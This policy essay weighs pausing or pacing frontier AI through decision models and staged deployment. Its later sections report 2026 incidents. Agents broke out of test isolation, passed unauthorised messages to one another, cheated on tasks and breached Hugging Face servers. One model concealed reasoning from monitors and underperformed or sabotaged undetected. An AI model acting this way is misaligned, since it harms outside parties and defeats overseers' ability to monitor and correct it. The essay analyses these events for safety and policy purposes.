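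So the objection is strong against one-sided restraint and weaker against a treaty that includes China, if such a treaty is possible. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The US treasury secretary said they would also work on sharing methods for testing advanced systems. This is more cooperation than Cowen expected in 2023. But the emergency system was still not working in mid-November 2026, and warning a rival about accidents requires far less trust than letting its inspectors into your data centres.

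A treaty also needs a way to deal with countries that refuse to join. Article XII of the Yudkowsky and Soares draft allows members to sabotage or destroy AI facilities, including by military force, as a last resort when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The force must be proportionate, and members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. But the target may be a country that never signed the treaty and so hasn't agreed to these terms.

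Steel's consistency test matters most here, because an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could plausibly start a nuclear war. If the treaty rests on the principle that governments must prevent anything that could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, that principle rules out the attack as well as the superintelligence. The drafters hold that a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. They would presumably reply that an attack is justified because it only risks a war, while a superintelligence would certainly bring disaster. That reply depends on comparing probabilities, so it won't persuade a government that puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent.

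Cowen's worry about strengthening the state applies here too. Scher and colleagues answer that going ahead carries the greater danger of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This assumes that somebody can control it. If nobody can, the danger is extinction, so their answer mainly helps persuade people who think developers will solve the control problem.

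### Could the benefits be as large as the harms?

Some supporters of precaution argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles the matter, because AI might also prevent an extinction. It could help people avoid a nuclear war or stop a pandemic, and if it made society richer, society might spend more on protecting itself.

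The mathematics supports their doubt. If extinction counts as minus infinity and every option has some chance of leading to it, every option has an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation can't rank them. But we can still compare the probabilities of extinction. Suppose that building superintelligence now would add a 10 percent chance of extinction but remove every other cause, which would otherwise have a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. Building would then raise the total risk from 2 to 10 percent, so the two options aren't equal even though humanity's survival is at stake in both.

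A temporary halt also gives up less than a permanent one. If other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, a 20-year halt exposes people to about a 2 percent risk that a perfectly protective superintelligence might have removed. Considering extinction alone, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 2 percentage points. That would justify a halt for someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, but not for someone who puts the whole risk at 1 percent. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out everyone who would die during the halt from diseases that AI might have cured.

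Supporters of the Statement can add that many of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Their press release calls for AI tools that solve particular problems in health and energy, and the draft treaty allows exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. If narrow tools could prevent the next pandemic, a halt would give up much less. But nobody has shown how much of the benefit narrow tools could provide, and the treaty's limits on research would probably slow work on some of them.

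Winter and Bullock themselves fall back on a rough rule that new technologies have usually brought a net benefit in the long run, but they allow exceptions. They think it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them, but that nobody could defend a private right to buy them. They expect transformative AI to have military uses that might be just as important, so they think governments will have to regulate it at some point. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about whether anyone will be able to recognise that point early enough. A footnote to the draft treaty rejects smaller steps that would only keep a shutdown possible, because the drafters are not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

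## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty for a longer delay, many supporters of a shorter one hope that the danger will become clearer while they wait. Delay has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if people are likely enough to learn something that changes what they do next, or to make the technology safer in the meantime.

### The value of keeping a choice open

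The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using choices such as whether to develop a natural area. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but they can't bring it back once they've dammed it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, building now has a hidden downside, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. Claude Henry reached much the same result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose irreversible projects too often.

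Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Even someone who doesn't mind risk should count it when a decision is hard to reverse and new information could change it. It can be a reason to delay a regulation that would still work if adopted later.

Suppose a developer can launch an AI system now. The system has a 95 percent chance of being benign and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 5 percent chance of being hazardous and doing 1000 of damage. Launching now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1000 = 45. If the developer waits a year, the benefit falls to 90. If the developer would always discover any hazard during that year, it launches only a benign system, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the developer would learn nothing, it launches anyway, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1000 = 35.5.

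Most real delays would fall in between. If the year reveals a hazard with probability q, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50q, which is more than 45 only if q is above 19 percent.

The value of waiting depends heavily on whether a launch can be reversed. If the developer could shut down a hazardous system after it had done only 100 of damage, launching now would be worth 95 − 5 = 90, while waiting would be worth 85.5 even with perfect detection.

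The chance of a hazard matters too, and in a less obvious way:

| Chance of hazard | Best choice if waiting is impossible | Waiting pays if it reveals a hazard more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | 99% |
| 2% | Launch | 49% |
| 5% | Launch | 19% |
| 10% | Never launch | 19% |
| 20% | Never launch | 64% |
| 50% | Never launch | 91% |

Information is most useful at intermediate levels of risk, where the decision is close. At a 1 percent risk, launching is so likely to be right that almost no test is worth giving up a tenth of the benefit. At a 50 percent risk, the sensible choice is not to launch, and only a very reliable test could make a launch safe enough.

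If waiting would reveal 95 percent of hazards, it is worthwhile at every probability in the table except 1 percent. People who put the danger between 2 and 50 percent could then agree to wait, even though they would disagree about what to do if waiting were impossible. But they would also have to agree that waiting would reveal that much, and it would reveal much less if the system behaved well when it recognised a test.

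### What a rival does to the calculation

The example assumes that nobody else launches during the wait. If a rival launches a similar system with the same hazard before the year is over, the developer loses the chance to prevent the damage, and waiting is worth only 35.5, as if the year had revealed nothing. With perfect detection and a probability r that the rival launches, waiting is worth 85.5 − 50r, which is more than 45 as long as r is below 81 percent.

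So the mere existence of a rival is a weak reason to hurry in this example. The reason gets stronger if waiting would reveal less or the rival is more careless. If the year would reveal only half of all hazards, waiting is better as long as the rival's launch is less than 62 percent likely. If the year would reveal every hazard but the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of being hazardous, the rival's launch is worth −19, and waiting is better only if that launch is less than 39 percent likely.

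These figures count benefits and harms to everyone. Waiting is less attractive for a company that would lose its customers to the rival in the meantime than it is for society as a whole.

### Does time teach, or does use?

In the launch example, we learn more just by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption about a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability by then. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

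In their numerical example, there is initially a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. The rest follow faster once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years.

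If the technology raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology can be worth adopting more slowly because one that improves faster also does more damage if it goes wrong. And when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay at the start gives up only a small share of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves generally adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may even adopt in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to keep the technology out of the most sensitive industries until a set date.

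The 40 and 60 years aren't estimates for AI, because they depend on the assumed 20-year average wait for a disaster. If the average wait were two years, the chance would fall from 20 to 3 percent after four years without a disaster, rather than after 40 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, an assumption they say they make mostly for simplicity.

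Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead asks what happens if harms come to light only when people use AI. He calls learning without use "lab learning". His model has two periods. In the first, society chooses how widely to adopt AI, and wider adoption makes people more likely to notice any harm. In the second, society can expand its use of AI or, if adoption is reversible, withdraw it.

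Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts nine-tenths as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 30 percent, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But adopters also learn for certain whether AI is harmful, and the 70 percent chance of continuing safely is worth 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7). So even someone who expects AI to do more harm than good should adopt it everywhere at once, provided they can withdraw it later.

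With the same invented values, the best first-period adoption is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | 69% |
| 30% | Full | None |
| 40% | None | None |

With these values, the cutoff for reversible adoption is about 39 percent. A formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript gives 61 percent, but the expected payoff from full adoption is already negative at 40 percent, so the formula appears to have a sign error. The error doesn't affect his main point that learning through use can justify faster adoption.

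Gans is mainly concerned with harms that people can notice and respond to, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument is much weaker for a hazard that kills everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from it. It is also weaker for a system that hides its intentions until people can no longer stop it. But people would probably learn more about AI by using it than by leaving it in a laboratory. Both models therefore allow limited, reversible use if it would reveal the hazards people fear.

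### Speed limits for a company that knows more than its regulator

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't undo this. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the rest of society. The regulator doesn't know how much the company knows or how reckless it is.

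Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up by each date. The regulator changes the cap as new evidence comes in, and the company can always go more slowly. They prove that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself with only its own information, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk.

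The payoffs in the launch example help show why. Society gains 100 from a benign system and loses 1000 from a hazardous one, so it should refuse a launch if the chance of a hazard is above about 9 percent. A company that gets the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the damage will want to launch unless the chance is above 50 percent. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator planned. If the company chooses to stay below it, it must know something, or expect to learn something, that worries even a company that ignores most of the harm, so society gains from its restraint.

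Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway. This matters because a company that expects a regulator to give in may change its behaviour to make that happen.

To decide where to set the cap, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and figures for its benefits and harms at every scale, none of which the theorem provides. People disagree about all of these for advanced AI. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo say there are still open questions about where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

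They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight. By June 2026, when they wrote, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them had taught people a great deal. This is some evidence about those systems, but a good outcome doesn't show that going ahead was the right decision. In the launch example, launching at once goes well 95 percent of the time, even though waiting with perfect detection is worth nearly twice as much.

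### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Nick Bostrom warned of the dangers of superintelligence in his earlier work, but now emphasises the harm of delaying it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where people who refuse to play are safe.

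In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

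This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people choose a date. Each year of waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk by a fixed percentage, but some people die before they can benefit. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which gives these delays:

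| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are worthwhile when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If research reduces the risk quickly, there is soon little reason to keep waiting, and if research achieves almost nothing, waiting usually isn't worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

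The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that a constant 1/40 of people, or 2.5 percent, die each year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But Bostrom's rate is about three times the actual rate for the next few years, which are the years that matter for a short delay.

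In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research becomes most productive once AGI exists and researchers can study the actual system. He expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year, and then much slower. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

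He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous a system is and keeps testing it. A system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent chance passes 90 percent of the time, so the developer can't reliably tell them apart after a few passes. Very dangerous systems, however, fail repeatedly. The developer does best by letting the launch date depend on the test results instead of fixing it in advance, which is another example of option value.

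Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should impose such a pause. A pause that came too early might discredit later warnings, and one with an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, progress might be explosive after the pause ended. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to pause, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. He thinks American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if they were equally advanced.

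### What the surgery comparison leaves out

Bostrom says he deliberately counts only people who are alive now. In earlier work, he argued that even a very long delay that made extinction less likely could be worthwhile to someone who also counts all future generations. His 97 percent figure therefore comes largely from whose lives he chooses to count.

Even people who care only about those now alive may have to count more than years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, and so do many other people. Suppose the average person values humanity's survival as much as W extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. Then building it is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below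 1,360/(1,400 + W). That cutoff is 97 percent if W is zero, as in Bostrom's calculation, 57 percent if W is 1,000 and 12 percent if W is 10,000. Nobody knows the right figure for W.

Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A surgeon normally asks the patient, but the developers of a superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and the objection would stand even if the paper's estimates of life expectancy were perfect.

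Other critics say Bostrom should compare superintelligence with more alternatives. Medical research might extend lives considerably without it, and he agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom has replied that he wouldn't adopt his paper's standpoint as his overall view, but thinks its implications are worth working out. He adds that governments usually act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live.

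That is a fair defence of the exercise. It also means a government can't use the paper to justify hurrying unless it is prepared to defend leaving out future people and consent.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

Bostrom's timing formula treats the danger from AI as a one-time risk at launch. But a powerful system may be dangerous for as long as it exists, and building the next one may bring a separate danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the two, using a distinction from Bostrom's earlier work. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given ability operates. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes.

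Suppose developers have to make five advances, each with a hazard of 0.02, and that operating the models adds a hazard of 0.005 a month. If the advances take 20 months, the total hazard is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. If they take 40 months, the hazard from the advances is still 0.1, but the hazard from operating the models doubles to 0.2. The total rises to 0.3 and the probability to about 26 percent.

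Extra time usually helps only if safety research is productive enough. Slowing down has made things worse because nobody used the extra time to make the models safer. The slower path becomes the safer one if research during the extra months cuts the total hazard by more than a third.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds this into a model of an AI company. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI models and safety research. The lessons from safety research make every later AI model less dangerous. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any milestone by more than a year, in case a rival catches up.

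His scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as irreversible loss of human control. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it almost six times to reach the cap. If the company devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes about 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, 18 at full speed plus a year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay within the cap and meet the deadline.

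One policy can keep both. The company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. It can therefore repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on more safety research. This works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

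Under the policy, customers receive 13 percent less value over five years than they otherwise would. They also lose everything they would have received in the first two years, because the company doesn't serve them until month 30. In the model, the company's computing power still grows fourfold each year, though a company with no customers for that long might struggle to pay for it.

Gan acknowledges that these numbers are judgements. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and he notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so he derives its productivity from another of the group's judgements, that strict safety rules would cut the 75 percent to about 40. The scenario therefore can't be evidence that a pause would work, because its estimate of how well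 research works comes from people who already expect it to work. It is more useful for showing what someone has to believe about research before promising both safety and speed.

One proposal Gan studies, from the AI Futures Project, is to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, which would slow development by about a year. If research produced nothing, this would raise the probability of catastrophe in the scenario by 5.4 percentage points.

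An early 12-month pause is an exception, because it would lower the probability by about 4.7 points even if research produced nothing. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so the company would spend less time afterwards operating each of the more dangerous models. This result assumes that rushing through an advance is no more dangerous than making it slowly, but Bostrom and others fear that a sudden burst of progress after a pause would be especially risky.

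Gan and Bostrom also seem to disagree about when to pause. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause works best at the start, when it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. This is because the early models are the least dangerous to operate, and what researchers learn from them protects against everything that follows. If later models make research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin the pause moves to month 9. Those assumptions are close to the ones behind Bostrom's preference for a late pause. But Gan's scenario starts when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering, so neither recommends a long halt with much weaker systems.

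### Would Amodei's pacing proposal meet these conditions?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan describes it, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI capabilities could gain a year or two for safety work, which would include making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Amodei had insisted in an earlier essay that pushing forward was the only option, according to Häggström, who criticised that essay.

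Amodei's case depends on what people would do with the extra time. He argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, this is the strongest reason to expect a slowdown to reduce the danger. But Gan points out that a regulator can't get a number from this argument. Research could become ten times as productive and still fall short of what the most capable systems require.

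The other difficulty is that rivals could catch up during the wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Only the lower end of Amodei's "year or two" fits within that time, and barely. If Scher and colleagues are right that the United States could gain only about six months by pausing alone, even a year is too long without an agreement.

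A longer lead also reduces how productive research has to be. In Gan's scenario, a company that can delay for six months can keep both promises only if research is at least 72 percent as productive as he assumes. The minimum falls to 57 percent with a year of delay and 41 percent with two years. An agreement with rivals is therefore most valuable to someone who doubts that safety research will go well. In his essay, Amodei also called for coordination within the industry and for global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Individual companies have paused some of their own work, but that doesn't stop a competitor from continuing.

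Someone who thinks the danger is around 1 percent may still decide that waiting a year or two gives up too much. In the launch example, a wait that loses a tenth of the benefit is worthwhile at that level of danger only if it reveals almost every hazard. The case for pacing is much stronger for someone who puts the danger at 10 percent, expects research to be productive, and thinks rivals can be persuaded to slow down too.

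Better evidence about safety research would help people on both sides. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can't rule out that the research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed has to accept the policy that gives up 13 percent of five-year services. A regulator who could rule out anything below the assumed productivity could keep the same promises and give up 4.1 percent.

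## Can deployment in stages supply the missing knowledge?

Developers can also learn about a system through staged deployment, in which they release it in steps and take each step only if the last one went well enough. Staged deployment did well in the invented payoff table for AI policy, but largely because the table assumed that early releases reveal a hazard before it does great harm. Several events in 2026 help show when that assumption holds.

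A developer using stages first gives limited access to a small group, perhaps a few hundred testers who can't use the system's most dangerous abilities, and watches what happens. Before starting, it sets a trigger, an observation that obliges it to act or reassess, such as three serious security breaches in 10,000 tasks. If there are fewer, it admits more people or lifts some restrictions. If there are three, it ends the trial and either restricts the system further or withdraws it. The developer should choose the number in advance because a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will find it easy to explain away the third breach.

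### From GPT-2 to capability thresholds

OpenAI tried a simple form of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then it had partly lost control of the timing, because two recent computer science graduates had published their own re-creation of the full model in August. OpenAI could have stopped at any step, but it couldn't have recalled the versions people had already downloaded.

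Leading companies now keep most of their strongest models on their own servers, where they can still restrict or withdraw them. They also decide on the next step differently, using safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

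A capability threshold can oblige a company to act before a model has harmed anyone, which a count of failures can't do. But tests may miss an ability, and under these frameworks the company that built the model usually decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### What early failures have to be like

Starting small is also common business advice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can run a limited AI pilot before paying for full deployment. The firm can abandon the pilot, so it never loses more than the pilot's cost. Tewari adds that this advice is incomplete unless the firm's experience carries over to the full-scale system.

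These assumptions fit a shop testing a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot promises a refund the shop doesn't offer, the customer complains, and the shop pays the refund and corrects the chatbot before more customers use it. The mistake was small, somebody noticed it, the shop could undo it, and it resembled the mistakes the chatbot would have made with more customers.

Staged deployment works when early failures are small, visible, reversible and representative of later ones. The failures of more capable systems may not meet these conditions. If a system copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control, the failure may be irreversible even before it does any damage. People won't see failures in a system that behaves well only while they are watching. Some failures appear only at scale. A thousand trading agents might cause a crash by all selling at once, and a pilot with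 ten would not reveal this risk.

### What a clean record can prove

Even when all four conditions hold, showing that failures are rare takes a very long record without any. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence. For small p the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

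| Uses in a row without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

After a pilot of 300 trials without a failure, a million uses could therefore still produce 10,000 failures. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and knowledge of how the system works may give good reason to think so, but the trials alone don't show it.

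The formula also shows that one stage can prove little about a much larger one. Suppose a company admits ten times as many users at each stage. After n clean uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next 10n uses could still produce about 30 failures, however large n is. That wouldn't matter much if the failures were mistaken refunds, but it would if each one could cause a catastrophe.

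Barrett and colleagues write that going from everyday reliability to the very high reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so its record keeps growing. AI companies often replace a model within months, and the old model's record then helps only if there is a good argument that the new one will behave the same way.

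Companies are trying to make such arguments more carefully. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends written safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. (In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful behaviour.) Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. But OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet match those industries' rigour, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

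### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did this mainly because they were trying to cheat on their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release to the public.

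There had been warnings, as OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left an unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised messages and internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
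| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents |

More than six weeks passed between the first signs of unauthorised internet access and the break-in. The early failures were small, and some people at OpenAI saw them, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week later. So the failures were visible only in that somebody could have understood what they meant.

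The damage was small compared with the disasters people fear. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. A company can replace credentials and rebuild servers, but it may not be able to make copied data private again. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

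OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to find out what the models could do. To measure a dangerous ability properly, developers who deploy in stages may have to remove some of the protections against it. The test can then be more dangerous than the release it is meant to make safer.

The incident also shows how easily the assumptions behind the zero-failure calculation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. If each agent had a 1 percent chance of joining, independent of the others, about 12 would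 have joined. Agents that can share discoveries don't act independently, so a run with 1,200 of them may be closer to a single trial than to 1,200 trials.

The setting also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into surrounding systems during this kind of test when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Even if the failure rate in the public product were at most 1 in 10,000, the rate during testing could therefore be 1 in 100.

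Some of the failures may also have made later ones more likely. OpenAI found that one training run had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. When such a failure goes unnoticed in training, the reward can teach the model to do it again.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it led to many changes. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A trigger fixed in advance like this might have stopped the evaluation in June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, its investigators had improved their monitors using hindsight about this incident, so the result may overstate how well the system would handle an unfamiliar failure.

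### Releasing Astra and holding back its successor

OpenAI followed the textbook procedure much more closely when it released GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't involved in the July incident. In August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

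This is a reasonable example of a threshold working, because OpenAI strengthened its safeguards while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed it. OpenAI also used what it learned in July to design a new test, which gave models the hardest tasks from the earlier evaluation along with fake opportunities to break into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, tried to break in in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

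OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports more mixed results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. But Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

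The number of flags would halve if misbehaviour halved or if the monitors noticed half as much of it. The test with fake opportunities suggests that Astra's behaviour did improve. But staged deployment requires people to see the remaining failures, and this seems to have become harder.

Astra's good results also didn't guarantee that the next version would do well. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the model had done badly on honesty. The two reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the release or cancelled it, but in mid-November the company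 still cited the model as one it was holding back. This is the clearest case in 2026 of the method working, because testing revealed a problem and the company gave up a planned release.

### What has happened since

Fixing the known weaknesses after the first escape didn't make OpenAI's system secure. In a second escape on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October after cutting off the training environments from the internet and setting teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The agents found more flaws, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI reacted much faster than it had in the summer.

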